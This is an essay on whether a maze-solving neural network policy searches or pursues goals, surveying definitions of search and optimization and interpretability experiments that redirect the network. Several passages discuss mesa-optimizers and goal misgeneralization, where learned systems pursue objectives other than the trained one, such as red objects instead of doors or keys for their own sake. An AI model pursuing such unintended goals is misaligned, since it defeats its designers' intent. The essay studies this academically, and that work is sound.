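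In the late 1980s, AI researchers debated how large such a stored policy has to be. Marcel Schoppers proposed in 1987 that a robot in an unpredictable world should carry a universal plan, which specifies an action for every possible situation. His example was a robot stacking blocks while a baby knocks them over. The winter 1989 issue of AI Magazine included Matthew Ginsberg's attack on universal plans, replies by David Chapman and Schoppers, and Ginsberg's answer.

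Ginsberg's *Universal Planning* uses a counting argument. With *n* yes-or-no sensors and *a* possible actions, there are (2ᵃ)^(2ⁿ) universal plans if a plan may trigger any combination of actions. A circuit of *g* gates can be wired in at most 16ᵍ(g + n)²ᵍ⁺ᵃ ways, so *g* has to grow roughly like 2ⁿ for the circuits to cover all the plans. With one action, that means about 31,000 gates for 20 sensors and about 15 billion for 40.

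The count covers all functions from situations to actions, and most of these are arbitrary. Schoppers replied that real planning problems have structure that a small plan can exploit. Ginsberg accepted that this was possible in principle but said Schoppers had yet to show it. As a counterexample, he gave the problem of stacking nine blocks to spell "fruitcake", which has more than 9! = 362,880 situations.

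In *Penguins Can Make Cake* (1989), Chapman described a system called Blockhead that solves this problem efficiently. The number of situations matters little here because a short rule covers them all. If the part of the word built so far is correct and both its top and the next letter's block are clear, that block goes in place. Otherwise, a clear block that isn't yet part of the word goes to the table. Each block goes to the table at most once and into the word at most once, so 18 moves are always enough.

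Ginsberg's other objections are stronger. Nils Nilsson had built a small universal plan for the fruitcake problem, but only by adding sensors that reported how much of the word was finished and which block to move first. As with the extra facts in Ståhlberg and colleagues' work, the sensors did much of the computation. Ginsberg also noted that if the baby keeps moving the first block while the robot fetches the second, a robot following a fixed rule will go back and forth forever, whereas a person might carry both blocks at once or lock the baby in the bathroom.

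Later results used complexity theory instead of counting. Bart Selman proved in 1994 that for some Blocks World goal, no small, fast universal plan always produces a shortest solution unless NP-complete problems have small circuits, which most researchers doubt. Jonsson and Bäckström extended this from shortest solutions to any solution, showing that universal plans of polynomial size and running time cannot always reach a reachable goal unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. This hierarchy is a series of complexity classes that begins with P and NP, and most researchers believe that its levels are all different.

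The proof turns a logic puzzle into a planning problem. The puzzle has n true-or-false variables and a list of clauses, each satisfied if at least one of its three conditions on the variables holds. The agent can set each variable only once, so it can't undo a mistake. Its goal is to tick off every clause, which it can do only once the variables satisfy that clause. The agent takes at most 8n³ + 2n actions, so if a small, fast policy chose each one, the whole episode would solve the puzzle with a polynomial amount of computation. Most researchers consider this impossible because the puzzle is NP-complete. If they are right, the serial steps added by acting aren't enough for a small, fast policy to solve this problem.

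Both limits matter, because a complete universal plan is easy to construct if either is removed. A plan of unlimited size can be a decision tree that stores the right action for every state and finds it by testing one fact at a time. With 20 facts, this takes 20 tests but up to about a million leaves. A plan with unlimited time can be a fixed program that computes a shortest plan at every step and carries out its first action. The decision tree is pure amortised optimisation, and the program is pure direct optimisation.

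Random choices help in some cases. Jonsson, Haslum and Bäckström (2000), in *Towards Efficient Universal Planning*, found a restricted class of problems for which small, fast universal plans with access to random numbers are complete in a probabilistic sense. Planning in this class is PSPACE-complete, as it is in general. When they tested a planner built this way against a deterministic one, neither was consistently faster.

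The maze network can't contain anything like the decision tree. There are about 10⁷⁵ ways to join the 169 fixed open squares of a 25×25 maze into a tree, while 3.5 million weights hold at most 112 million bits at 32 bits each. The network therefore had to learn a compact rule. The cheese always lay near the top-right corner, so a preference for moving up and right could supply a direction without any tracing. That preference would help where the correct branch leads up and right, but it would fail at a junction like J, where both branches look equally good.

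Ginsberg suggested that behaviour counts as cognitive if an agent can improve it by using more mental resources. A feedforward network does the same amount of computation for every decision, however hard the decision is. If its stored rule doesn't fit the maze and one pass isn't enough to compare the branches, the agent can only get new information by moving.

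## Does moving through the world count as search?

In the everyday sense, a mouse that walks through a maze until it reaches the cheese is searching. Computer scientists also use the word when a program generates candidate routes and compares them before any movement. Whether an agent's trajectory counts as search therefore depends on the definition. The main definitions disagree about whether the candidates have to be inside the system and whether the system has to compare anything at all.

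### Candidates inside the system

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans, policies or similar things for those that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". They ask when training, which is itself a search through possible weights, will produce a network that runs its own search. They call such a network a mesa-optimizer.

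Under this definition, a system's behaviour doesn't determine whether it is an optimizer. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it doesn't search. A designer did the searching earlier by comparing possible caps.

Two walkers in an open room show how strict the definition is. The first adds up weighted positions, as described earlier, and moves in the direction given by the sign of the sum. The second computes the distance from each of the four neighbouring squares to the target and moves to the closest one. If they break ties the same way, they make the same move from every square. Only the second meets the definition, because it scores candidates against an explicit distance, and its search space contains just those four squares.

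*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* defines search as evaluating a number of candidates and then returning the best one, and it counts a process as more search-like the more candidates it considers. Its typical examples are gradient descent, the usual method for training networks, and A*, a route-finding algorithm that extends the most promising partial routes first. Its example of a process that isn't search is a thermostat. The maze network ends each pass with probabilities for five actions, so an agent that takes the most likely action compares five numbers. That makes the agent similar to the thermostat, unless the network's earlier layers compare whole routes. The five probabilities don't show whether they do.

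The alignment researcher John Wentworth rejected this definition in the comments on the essay. He described general search as a process that takes a description of any problem from a broad class and returns a plan that solves it. Listing candidates, in his view, is just one way to do that, and an inefficient one. When a reader objected that this would include lookup tables, Wentworth replied that it excludes methods that work for only a few problems. A program that returns a route for any map and target would qualify, but a stored list of moves for one maze would not.

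### Selection and control

Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, thought Hubinger and colleagues' definition left out too much. A plant can be a far more powerful optimizer than a bottle cap without comparing any plans. He proposed two clusters, selection and control, but said he had no precise formal definition of either.

A selection process can produce any candidate at any time and gets feedback on how good each one is. Trying one candidate doesn't change the quality of the others, and only the final choice matters. Demski's example is simulated annealing, an algorithm that repeatedly makes random changes to a candidate solution and accepts changes for the worse less and less often. A controller instead follows a single course of events. Demski's example is a heat-seeking missile, which gets partial feedback on the way, can't undo a turn, and gets full feedback only when the flight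 is over.

This difference affects how we measure success. Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested measuring optimization by how small a target a process hits in the space of possibilities. A program that compares eight routes and returns the single best one has picked one out of eight, which is three bits. If a mouse reaches the cheese in 40 moves, the number of bits depends on which alternatives we count, and nothing about the mouse or the maze makes one choice correct. If only one sequence of 40 moves reaches the cheese, and we count all sequences of four directions, the mouse has hit one in 4⁴⁰, or 80 bits. If we count only moves into open squares, and each square on the route offers two, it has hit one in 2⁴⁰, or 40 bits.

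Demski looked for a single feature to separate selection from control and found exceptions to each. A gambler choosing among slot machines can return to any machine, and the odds don't depend on earlier pulls, so the problem resembles selection. But every pull costs money, so Demski counts the problem as control. He counts evolution as selection, although it tests its candidates as living organisms and, as critics pointed out, can't jump to a distant design or go back to an earlier one. He also considered whether selection and control might be two ways of analysing the same system. For example, a chess program selects among the lines of play it examines and controls the one game it is playing.

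### Weighing rocks

Wentworth thinks the difference between search in a map and search in the territory is usually where the candidates are. The first runs over things in a model, and the second runs over things in the world. His example is picking from a pile of rocks the heaviest one that doesn't exceed a reference weight.

Suppose the reference weighs 500 grams and the rocks weigh 430, 610, 470, 520, 490 and 455 grams. The searcher has only a balance, so she never learns these numbers. She compares each rock with the reference and throws away any that are heavier. Otherwise she compares the rock with the best one so far and keeps the heavier of the two.

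| Rock | Against the reference | Against the best so far | Best rock afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 430 g | lighter | none yet | 430 g |
| 610 g | heavier | – | 430 g |
| 470 g | lighter | heavier | 470 g |
| 520 g | heavier | – | 470 g |
| 490 g | lighter | heavier | 490 g |
| 455 g | lighter | lighter | 490 g |

This takes nine weighings. For n rocks it takes at most 2n − 1, because the first acceptable rock has nothing to compete with.

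To search in a map, she would weigh the reference and every rock, enter the weights in a spreadsheet and run the same procedure on the list. Then she would have to find the winning rock in the pile, which could be hard if she hadn't labelled the rocks. Wentworth's main point is that the two kinds of search can use the same algorithm and differ only in what the algorithm runs on.

The best rock so far, set aside on the ground, serves as external working memory. The searcher doesn't have to remember its weight or even that it exists, as long as she looks at the spot where she puts such rocks. The balance also shows which comparison she is making. If the other pan holds the reference and the new rock is lighter, she next weighs the new rock against the best one. If the other pan holds another rock, she keeps the heavier of the two. A memoryless policy that sees the ground and the balance could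 therefore carry out the whole search. If someone kicked the best rock back into the pile, the search would lose its result, and the policy would treat the next acceptable rock as the first.

Making a map takes effort in advance but saves effort when someone reuses it. For 100 rocks and 20 different reference weights, the search on the ground takes up to 20 × 199 = 3,980 weighings, while the spreadsheet takes 120. The search on the ground relies only on the balance, whereas the map adds sources of error. The scale may drift during the weighing, or the searcher may match an entry to the wrong rock.

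### Searching while moving

Researchers in classical AI had been studying agents that search by moving for decades before this debate. Classical search algorithms normally worked out a complete solution before the first move. Korf (1987), in *Real-Time Heuristic Search*, pointed out that such algorithms are no use to a system that has to commit to a move earlier, and introduced an algorithm for systems that carry out their actions instead of simulating them. Search in which an agent alternates between computing and acting is usually called online search.

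Koenig (1996), in *Agent-Centered Search*, contrasts search in memory with situated search, which he describes as the process of achieving a goal in the world. An agent-centered method searches in memory, but only in a small region around the agent's current state, before it commits to the next action. Search in memory can jump to any state that looks promising, whereas a situated agent has to travel there and may find it difficult or impossible to go back.

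The previous section described an agent with a lookahead of 30 that stepped back and forth between two squares of a blocked corridor. If its network looks ahead by examining squares, the agent works like an agent-centered method. It got stuck because it kept no record of what it had found. Korf's later algorithm, Learning Real-Time A* (LRTA*), fixes this by storing a number for every square it visits.

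Suppose a corridor runs from a junction J through square D to square E, where it ends at a wall. The target is behind that wall, two squares from E. The only open route leaves J through square U and takes eight moves. If walls are ignored, the distance to the target is 4 from J, 3 from D, 2 from E and 5 from U. It is 6 from the square after U, then falls with every step along the route. A walker that starts at J and always moves to the neighbouring square with the lowest distance goes to D, then E, and alternates between them forever.

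LRTA* starts with the same estimates. Before each move, it replaces the estimate of its current square with

h(s) = 1 + min h(s′),

where s′ ranges over the neighbouring squares, and then moves to the neighbour with the lowest estimate. At E the only neighbour is D, with an estimate of 3, so the estimate of E rises to 4. Back at D, both neighbours now have 4, so D rises to 5. If ties go to the square nearer the open route, the agent returns to J, whose neighbours D and U both have 5. J rises to 6 and the agent leaves through U. It arrives after 12 moves, four of them wasted in the dead end. If it keeps the numbers and starts again from J, it needs 12 moves once more, and on the third attempt it goes straight to the target in eight.

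LRTA* reaches the target in any finite environment in which no action can make the target unreachable. The agent could write its numbers in chalk on the floor. The network would then be memoryless, and the floor would hold what the agent learned on this run and on earlier ones.

The standard AI textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence*, uses a broader definition of search. Hill climbing moves to a better neighbouring state until there is none, and Russell and Norvig call it an online search algorithm already because it keeps only the current state in memory. A program that gets stuck can restart hill climbing from a random state, but an agent with a body can't, so they discuss random walks as a fallback and LRTA* as a better one.

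### Thought as substitute trial

The psychologist Donald Campbell asked the reverse question, whether thinking is a kind of movement. *Without Miracles* (Cziko, 1995) describes Campbell's theory that every real gain in knowledge comes from blind variation and selective retention. This process needs a source of variation, a consistent way of selecting, and a way of preserving what was selected.

Cziko explains the idea with a blind man who wants to leave an unfamiliar house. At first he has to feel his way along the walls and may fall down the stairs. With a cane, he can make some of these trials without moving his body, and with a device that measures distances by infrared light, he can scan the whole room from one spot. For Campbell, vision does the same job as the infrared device, and planning extends this to imagined actions. He described visually supported thought as a "substitute trial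 and error of potential locomotions". Someone fitting a piano into a living room can imagine moving the sofa and reject the idea without lifting anything.

In this account, walking into a dead end and imagining walking into it are the same process, but they take different amounts of time and effort. A mouse that receives a picture of the whole maze can use it instead of feeling its way along the walls, whether or not its network does anything like planning.

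Problem solving without memory is near the bottom of Campbell's hierarchy. Cziko's example is the bacterium *E. coli*, which swims in a fairly straight line while conditions improve and otherwise tumbles and sets off in a random direction. It doesn't remember which direction it just gave up, so it may choose the same one again. But it isn't strictly memoryless, because it has to compare current conditions with those a moment ago to detect improvement.

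Bickhard and Campbell (2003), in *Variations in Variation and Selection*, also apply Campbell's idea to non-living things, such as the gravel on a road. Tyres knock the stones in all directions, and the stones collect at the edges because nothing moves them from there. A state that a process can enter but not leave is an absorbing state, and if the process can always reach such a state, it will eventually end up in one. The cheese is an absorbing state for the mouse because reaching it ends the episode.

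### Five cases

The table applies these definitions to five things that reach a low point or a target. Wentworth lists flowing water as an example, and Demski's missile resembles the walker that heads for its target. The other classifications follow from the definitions.

| Case | Optimizer (Hubinger and colleagues) | Selection or control (Demski) | Map or territory (Wentworth) | Online search | Variation and selection (Campbell) |
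|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water running downhill | no | weak control | territory | no | only in the broadest sense |
| Walker that heads straight for the target | no, or barely | control | territory | yes | no |
| Random walker | no | fits neither well | territory | yes | yes |
| Explorer that marks squares and backtracks | depends on the system's boundary | some of both | territory | yes | yes |
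| Planner that computes a route and then walks it | yes | selection, then control | map | no, unless it replans | yes, in thought |

Water is the hardest case for the broad definitions. A drop follows the slope into a hollow and stays there without trying an alternative. A steady stream can escape by filling the hollow until water spills over the lowest part of the rim. This is close to what LRTA* does when it raises its estimates in a dead end until another direction looks better. The water level records how much has already flowed in, so the stream has a kind of working memory that the drop lacks. But no part of the stream uses that record to make a choice, and a definition that counts its movement as search would also count almost everything that settles.

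The random walker is a poor controller because it doesn't steer. It resembles selection because it tests one square after another and keeps the one with the target, but it can only test squares next to its current one. Bickhard and Campbell's gravel has the same structure.

The definitions disagree about the explorer because of where its search takes place. It enters a branch, marks the squares, finds a dead end, returns and takes an unmarked exit. If the system is only its network, the candidates are outside it and it isn't an optimizer. If the marked floor is part of the system, as the dictionary was in Schuurmans's universal machine, the candidates are inside it. Even then, the explorer only checks whether it has found the target, which is a very limited objective function.

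The planner meets Hubinger and colleagues' definition if it compares routes by length and returns the shortest. Its walk adds nothing to the search, because the planner would have found the same route without moving.

### Trying, comparing and abandoning

Much of the disagreement arises because people use "search" for three different abilities: trying alternatives, comparing their outcomes, and abandoning a bad one for another.

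The drop and the straight walker have none of these. The straight walker corrects itself after a slip, but it only returns to the same course. The random walker tries alternatives and leaves them without comparing anything. It may turn around one square before the target or enter the same dead end ten times, because the result of a trial doesn't affect what it does next.

The explorer tries a branch, abandons it because it failed, and doesn't go back in. But it doesn't rank its options, because it stops at the first success. If the maze held several pieces of cheese and the explorer had to bring home the largest, it would need to carry the largest piece it had found so far, like the person with the rocks, and would then have all three abilities. The planner also has all three, but uses them in memory.

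Comparing options requires working memory, because the system has to hold one result while it obtains the next. Permanently abandoning a bad option also requires working memory. In an open room, the system does not need to compare options or permanently abandon any.

In a tree maze where only the mouse's position changes, a successful run of a deterministic memoryless policy never enters a wrong branch, as shown earlier, so its trajectory is the solution. Textbook online search and Wentworth's search in the territory both include this policy, although it tries no alternatives during the episode. If the network compares routes, it does so within a single pass.

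The agent did try alternatives during training, and its weights preserve what worked. This meets Campbell's three requirements. He also held that shortcuts such as vision and instinct contain knowledge that earlier trial and error produced. Hubinger and colleagues similarly separate the learning algorithm, which they call the base optimizer, from the network, which may or may not be an optimizer too.

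A policy that samples its actions can enter a wrong branch and leave it, as *E. coli* can give up a direction. This is much weaker than backtracking. Suppose a policy enters a dead-end branch of 20 squares and can't see the end from the entrance. It steps forward or back with equal probability on every square but the last, where it must turn back. On each visit, it has a 1 in 20 chance of reaching the end, and an average visit lasts 40 steps. It therefore takes an average of 20 visits and 800 steps to reach the end once and come out. An explorer that remembers its direction needs only one visit of 40 steps.

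Changing the probabilities doesn't solve the problem, because favouring one direction slows the trip back, as with the routing rules. Once the policy can read and write marks, it can behave differently on the way out and so run the explorer's search.

### Does the distinction hold up?

One objection is that maps are part of the territory. The spreadsheet is a pattern in a physical machine, and someone could replace it by laying out the rocks in order of weight. Sorting 100 rocks with a balance takes at most 573 comparisons by a standard method, and finding the right place for a new reference weight then takes at most seven. It is unclear whether the row of rocks is a map or the territory. Most real agents also use both, like a walker who checks a map on her phone at one corner and reads the street signs at the next.

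The difference is one of degree, and Koenig's remarks about travel and backtracking give a way to measure it. It depends on what the agent loses in a failed trial and whether it can undo the trial. A chess player who tries out moves on a spare board moves physical pieces, but a blunder there doesn't affect the game, so the board works as a map. In Sokoban, the agent can simulate pushing a box into a corner without harm, but it can't undo that push on the real board. For a mouse in a maze with fixed walls, the difference is small because the mouse can always walk back, so a wrong turn only wastes time.

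A different objection is that control is what remains once search is no longer necessary. One can find the lowest point of x² − 6x + 11 by trying x = 0, 1, 2 and so on and comparing the results, or by setting the slope, 2x − 6, to zero, which gives x = 3 directly. A comment under the essay on gradient descent says that "an infinitely efficient search is just optimal control", because such a search would never consider a worse option. On this view, the straight walker already has the answer that a search would give, so it isn't a primitive searcher.

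That is right about the open room, so we can't infer much about how good a policy is from the absence of search. But search can also help agents who know how their environment works. Demski replies with the example of chess, where the player knows the rules perfectly and nothing is hidden or random. Search is useful there because no one has a rule that finds the best move with little computation. A maze is in between, since such a rule is enough at some junctions but not at others.

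The remaining objection is that the label matters less than what a system does when its surroundings change. Suppose a new wall blocks the shortest route after the planner has computed it, but a longer route stays open. The planner, the clearest optimizer in the table, walks into the wall. The straight walker may get stuck there too. The explorer backs out and finds the other route, and the random walker eventually arrives, though Hubinger and colleagues would probably not call either of them an optimizer.

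A planner that looked again and replanned would do best, so the failure comes from the missing feedback, not the search. Hubinger and colleagues worry about a different failure. They expect a system that computes its actions from an internal objective to keep pursuing that objective in unfamiliar situations, even if it differs from the one its designers rewarded. In their example, an agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, it might reliably head for the red objects.

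They assume that search gives a system enough structure for this kind of consistency. They call the assumption reasonable but say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient. At least in an open room, search isn't necessary, because a policy that had learned to step toward the nearest red thing would make the same mistake without comparing any plans.

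## Is the movement directed at a goal?

A thermostat steers toward a target without searching. It switches the heater on when the room is colder than the setting and off when the room is warmer. Whether a system has a goal is therefore a separate question from whether it searches.

Matthew Barnett gives an example of a feedforward network in *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?* (2019), a reply to Hubinger and colleagues. In a maze with keys and chests, an agent earns a reward for opening a chest and needs a key to do so. Going to the nearest key usually leads to a reward, so training may produce a network that just moves toward a key if one is in sight and otherwise follows the wall. Barnett calls this a heuristic because the network generates no routes and only compares the scores of its few actions in the last layer.

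If the training mazes hold one key and ten chests, every key is useful. In a new maze with ten keys and one chest, an agent following the same rule goes after all ten keys, although nine are useless. An agent that wanted keys for their own sake would do the same. Barnett therefore argued that researchers should worry about any system that competently does something very harmful in new situations, whether or not it contains an optimizer.

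One reader replied that this category is too broad, and preferred to focus on systems that it makes sense to describe as pursuing a goal different from the one training rewarded. The narrower category may include the key collector, but it needs a test for when that description makes sense. "It wants keys" predicts the agent's moves well until a key is in plain view behind a wall. An agent pursuing the key would walk around the wall, while one following Barnett's rule would push against it.

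### Flint's optimizing systems

Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* (2020) defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move toward a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, called the basin of attraction, and continues to do so if something disturbs it on the way. A system can meet this definition without running a search or storing a goal.

One of Flint's examples is a program that computes the square root of 2. It starts with x = 1 and repeatedly changes x to lower (x² − 2)², until x is about 1.414. If someone overwrites x while the program runs, the later steps bring it back toward 1.414. Billiard balls rolling around a table behave differently, because moving one of them changes where they all come to rest.

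Flint doesn't count a feedforward network that identifies faces as an optimizing system, since it turns one image into one answer and stops. The maze network by itself doesn't count either, for the same reason. Flint's definition fits only the network and the maze together, because the tendency to reach the cheese comes from the loop between them.

In a 25×25 tree maze with fixed walls, the configuration is the mouse's position, and the target set is the one square with the cheese. If a deterministic policy chooses the right move everywhere, the basin contains all 337 squares, and wrong moves shrink it. If the cheese is in a dead end and the policy chooses the wrong move on the square next to it, only the cheese's own square remains in the basin, and the system no longer qualifies.

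But the mouse still ends up in one of the traps described earlier, and Flint's definition applies there too, with the trap as the target set.

Flint compares optimizing systems along three dimensions. Robustness is the range of disturbances a system can withstand. The maze system tolerates moving the mouse within the basin, but would probably fail if the network's weights were scrambled. Duality is how clearly a system divides into a part that optimizes and a part that is optimized. The network is clearly separate from the mouse's position, which it optimizes, whereas a growing tree has no separate part that grows the rest. Retargetability is whether a microscopic change can give the system a new target. Changing a few memory cells can make a robot carry a vase somewhere else, but a microscopic change generally won't make a ball roll to a different place in a valley.

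The definition doesn't specify how small the target set has to be. A mouse that always moves right in an open 25×25 room ends up in the rightmost column from any of the 625 squares, and it returns there if someone moves it. That column has 25 squares, whereas a mouse that heads for the cheese ends up on a single square. Both mice fit the definition, although the first ignores everything in the room. Flint accepts that optimization comes in degrees, so he can call the first mouse a weak case, but then the definition doesn't separate goal-directed movement from habit.

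The answer also depends on which starting points someone chooses to consider, even if the system itself stays the same. Flint excludes a capped bottle of water from optimizing systems because the target set, water inside the bottle, is the same as the basin, the set of starting points. A reader pointed out that the basin could also include water outside the bottle. A bottle with a cap that let water in but not out would then qualify as an optimizing system, because it would gradually collect all the water in a sealed room.

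### Persistence, plasticity and the intentional stance

Mid-twentieth-century philosophers of science, including Richard Braithwaite and Ernest Nagel, looked for observable signs of goal-directed behaviour. One was persistence, meaning that the system makes up for disturbances and keeps going toward the same end. Another was plasticity, meaning that it can reach that end by different routes or from different starting points. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, lists similar criteria, resilience and adaptation, among the components of goal-directed behaviour.

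A test of persistence adds little to a test of plasticity for a deterministic memoryless mouse, because a mouse moved to another square mid-episode does exactly what it would have done if it had started there. An observer can therefore measure both by starting the mouse once from every open square. A tree maze has only one simple route from each square to the cheese, so the mouse can show plasticity only by succeeding from different starts or in different mazes.

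In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), Daniel Dennett held that treating a system as having beliefs and desires is justified to the extent that it helps to predict the system's behaviour. Taking the intentional stance means predicting that the system will do what would satisfy its desires if its beliefs were true. He didn't require the system to contain an explicit goal. Someone could compute the maze network's every move from its 3.5 million weights without mentioning cheese, but "it is going to the cheese" is a much shorter description and often predicts the move correctly.

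Barnett thinks that such descriptions are useful mainly for people who haven't looked inside. Once we know that the key collector follows walls and approaches visible keys, that rule predicts its behaviour better. This is compatible with Dennett's standard, by which a description is no longer justified if an equally simple one predicts better. *Math for AI safety* (2026) calls the intentional stance increasingly useful for AI agents but says there is still no mathematical definition of goals and beliefs.

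Examining a system's internals can also reveal a goal representation when the system seems to have none. *Defining AI Agents* includes a scale by Chiappetta and Mahari (2026) whose lowest level for purpose is "No goal representation; behavior purely reactive." A memoryless policy is reactive by construction, but it can still represent its target internally.

### Redirecting the maze network

In 2023, Mini and colleagues found such a representation in the maze network. They placed the cheese outside the region it had occupied during training and studied 5,239 runs in mazes where the routes to the cheese and to the top-right corner split at a point they called the decision square. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4 percent of these runs and went toward the corner in many of the others.

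Three distances predicted the outcome with 82.4 percent accuracy: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, and both the walking distance and the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese. Straight-line distance would not affect a policy that responded only to the number of steps. Mini and colleagues conclude that the visual closeness of the cheese attracts the mouse. The evidence from the straight-line distance between the decision square and the cheese is weak, because leaving it out lowered the accuracy only to 81.7 percent.

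Halfway through the network, its 32,768 numbers form 128 grids of 16×16, called channels. By inspecting these, the researchers found 11 channels with high values near the cheese. They then replaced the values in those 11 channels with values from another maze. The most likely action at the decision square changed in 40 percent of 200 mazes when the other maze had the cheese in a different place, and in 11 percent when it had the cheese in the same place. So the 11 channels influence the decision mainly, but not only, through the position of the cheese.

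The researchers next edited the channels by hand. In every forward pass, they set one number in channel 55 to 5.5, at the grid position that matched their chosen target square. The mouse often went to that part of the maze, even when the real cheese was somewhere else. Some targets didn't work, especially those far from the route to the top-right corner.

To measure the effect, they removed the cheese and calculated how likely the edited network was to take each move on the direct path to the target. If the path has t moves, the score is

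P = (π(a₀ | s₀) × π(a₁ | s₁) × … × π(aₜ₋₁ | sₜ₋₁))^(1/t),

which is the geometric mean of the probabilities. In 13×13 mazes, the average score over all targets was 0.647 with one channel edited and 0.695 with all 11 edited. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better still, so the network must also track the cheese in other ways.

On a path of 20 moves with a score of 0.695, the probability that the mouse walks straight to the target is 0.695²⁰, or about 0.0007, rather than 0.695. With a score of 0.647, it is about 0.0002.

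The probability of arriving at all can be much higher, since the mouse can correct a wrong move. If it steps forward with probability 0.695 and back otherwise, it gains 0.39 squares per step on average and covers 20 squares in about 50 steps. But a mouse that almost never arrives can have the same score. If its chance of moving forward is 0.95 on nineteen squares and 0.0018 on one, the score is again about 0.69, and getting past that one square takes more than 1,100 steps on average.

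### What the edit shows

The experiment shows that the later layers use the target position held in these channels, and that each pass computes this position again from the image. The network keeps nothing between steps, so the researchers had to repeat the edit in every pass. If they had stopped halfway along the route, the mouse would have chosen its next move as if the edit had never happened. The recurrent Sokoban networks described earlier carry plans from move to move, but the mouse's steady course toward the target doesn't show that it did.

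The experiment also doesn't show whether the network plans within a single pass. The edit could redirect the mouse whether the later layers trace a route to the target or only combine the target's direction with the positions of nearby walls.

It is also unclear whether the edit changed the goal or the network's information about where the goal is. Turning down a thermostat's dial makes the room colder. So does holding a match under its temperature sensor, because the sensor then reads too high. In Dennett's terms, the dial setting corresponds to a desire and the sensor reading to a belief. The edit in channel 55 may be more like the match, since the later layers behave as if the cheese were somewhere else.

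Another experiment by Mini and colleagues suggests the same thing. They recorded the network's activations at the start of a maze with and without the cheese, and called the difference the cheese vector. Subtracting this vector from the activations made the mouse much less likely to head for the cheese, and often had the same effect as removing the cheese from the image. Adding the vector had no effect. If the vector controlled how strongly the network pursued cheese, adding it should have made the mouse more likely to go there, unless the pursuit was already as strong as it could be.

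They also built a vector for the top-right corner from the difference between the network's activations in a maze with an open path to that corner and in the same maze without one. Adding this vector made the mouse more likely to head for the corner, but subtracting it didn't make the mouse less likely to do so. So the network's attraction to the corner can't be a single quantity that this vector raises and lowers.

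### How much credit belongs to the maze?

Walls limit a mouse's options, which can make aimless movement look purposeful. In the mazes described here, every second square on a route is a link with only two exits, so on a route of 20 moves, ten of the 20 squares the mouse leaves are links.

Suppose three of the other ten squares have three exits and the rest have two. A mouse that never turned back would face only three choices, each between two exits, and could take at most 2³ = 8 routes. Someone could send it to as many as eight places by changing those three decisions.

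The maze network gets less help from the walls, because even in a plain corridor it has to choose between forward and back. It therefore needs 20 correct choices on this route. If it chose among its five actions at random, it would score 0.2 on Mini and colleagues' measure. If it avoided walls and picked an open exit at random, it would score

((1/2)¹⁷ × (1/3)³)^(1/20) ≈ 0.47.

By this rough estimate, recognising walls accounts for much of the gap between 0.2 and 0.647. Some of the rest comes from the network's tendency to move toward the top-right corner, which helps with targets along that route. That tendency doesn't fully explain it, because edits to the cheese-tracking channels raised the score for targets at every distance from the route.

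MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, built the difficulty of the target into their measure. They follow Dennett and ask how much better we can predict a policy's actions by assuming that it pursues a given goal than by guessing at random. For every level of success, they construct the most random policy that achieves it. These policies, π_β, range from aimless to perfect as the parameter β grows. The score uses whichever one predicts the actual policy π best:

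MEG(π) = max_β E[ Σₜ (ln π_β(aₜ | sₜ) − ln(1/|A|)) ],

where |A| is the number of available actions and E is the average over episodes.

In the simplest example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and goes toward it with probability 0.8. The best prediction also gives "toward the cheese" a probability of 0.8, so its average log-probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing gives ln ½ = −0.69, and the score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, and so does one that always runs away from it, because its behaviour is equally predictable from the position of the cheese.

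The score is zero if the mouse's actions can't affect whether it reaches the cheese, as when a conveyor belt carries it there. On a 4×10 grid, MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the goal from one square to several and tested an optimal policy for each size. The score fell as the goal got larger, because more policies do well on an easier goal, which makes success weaker evidence of pursuing it.

Researchers using the measure still have to limit the candidate goals, for example to goals about the agent's position, because every deterministic policy gets the maximum score for the goal of taking exactly the actions it takes. The mouse that always moves right is perfectly directed at moving right. And in the maze network's training levels, the cheese was always near the top-right corner, so a policy that pursued cheese would have behaved almost the same on those levels as one that pursued the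 corner.

### Would the policy change if its actions had different effects?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a stricter condition, defining an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A rock may happen to block a pipe perfectly, but it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider. The paper argues that definitions based only on what a system actually does can mistake such a rock for an agent.

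Their example is a mouse in the middle of three icy squares. When it chooses a side, it ends up there with probability 0.75 and on the other side with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, but the mouse can't see it. Choosing right finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and choosing left finds it with probability 0.30. If the probability that the cheese is on the right changes to 0.1, these numbers swap, and a mouse that learns from repeated trials will start choosing left.

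By this test, neither a thermostat nor a trained policy with fixed weights is generally an agent. If someone replaced the heater with a cooler, the thermostat would still switch it on whenever the room was too cold, making the room colder. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent, and likewise a policy together with its training. They conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

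The maze network responds when the cheese is moved, without a change in its policy, because the cheese is visible in the image. But if someone swapped the effects of its "left" and "right" actions, it would keep choosing "left" when the cheese was on the left and move further away each time. MacDermott and colleagues' measure could give the network a high score before the swap, since the measure only evaluates behaviour under the conditions tested.

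### Disturbing the agent

Experimenters can disturb a mouse in several ways to tell whether it is heading for the cheese, following a habit or repeating a memorised route. The table shows how three kinds of deterministic policy should respond. The first two are memoryless, and the third follows a list of moves fixed at the start.

| Disturbance | Reads the position of the cheese | Habit of going up and right | Fixed list of moves |
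|---|---|---|---|
| Move the mouse to another square | heads for the cheese from there | goes up and right from there | makes the remaining moves from the wrong square |
| Move the cheese to another branch | turns toward it at the next step | no change | no change |
| Block the usual route and open another | takes the new route if one pass is enough to find it | takes it only if it leads up and right | walks into the new wall |
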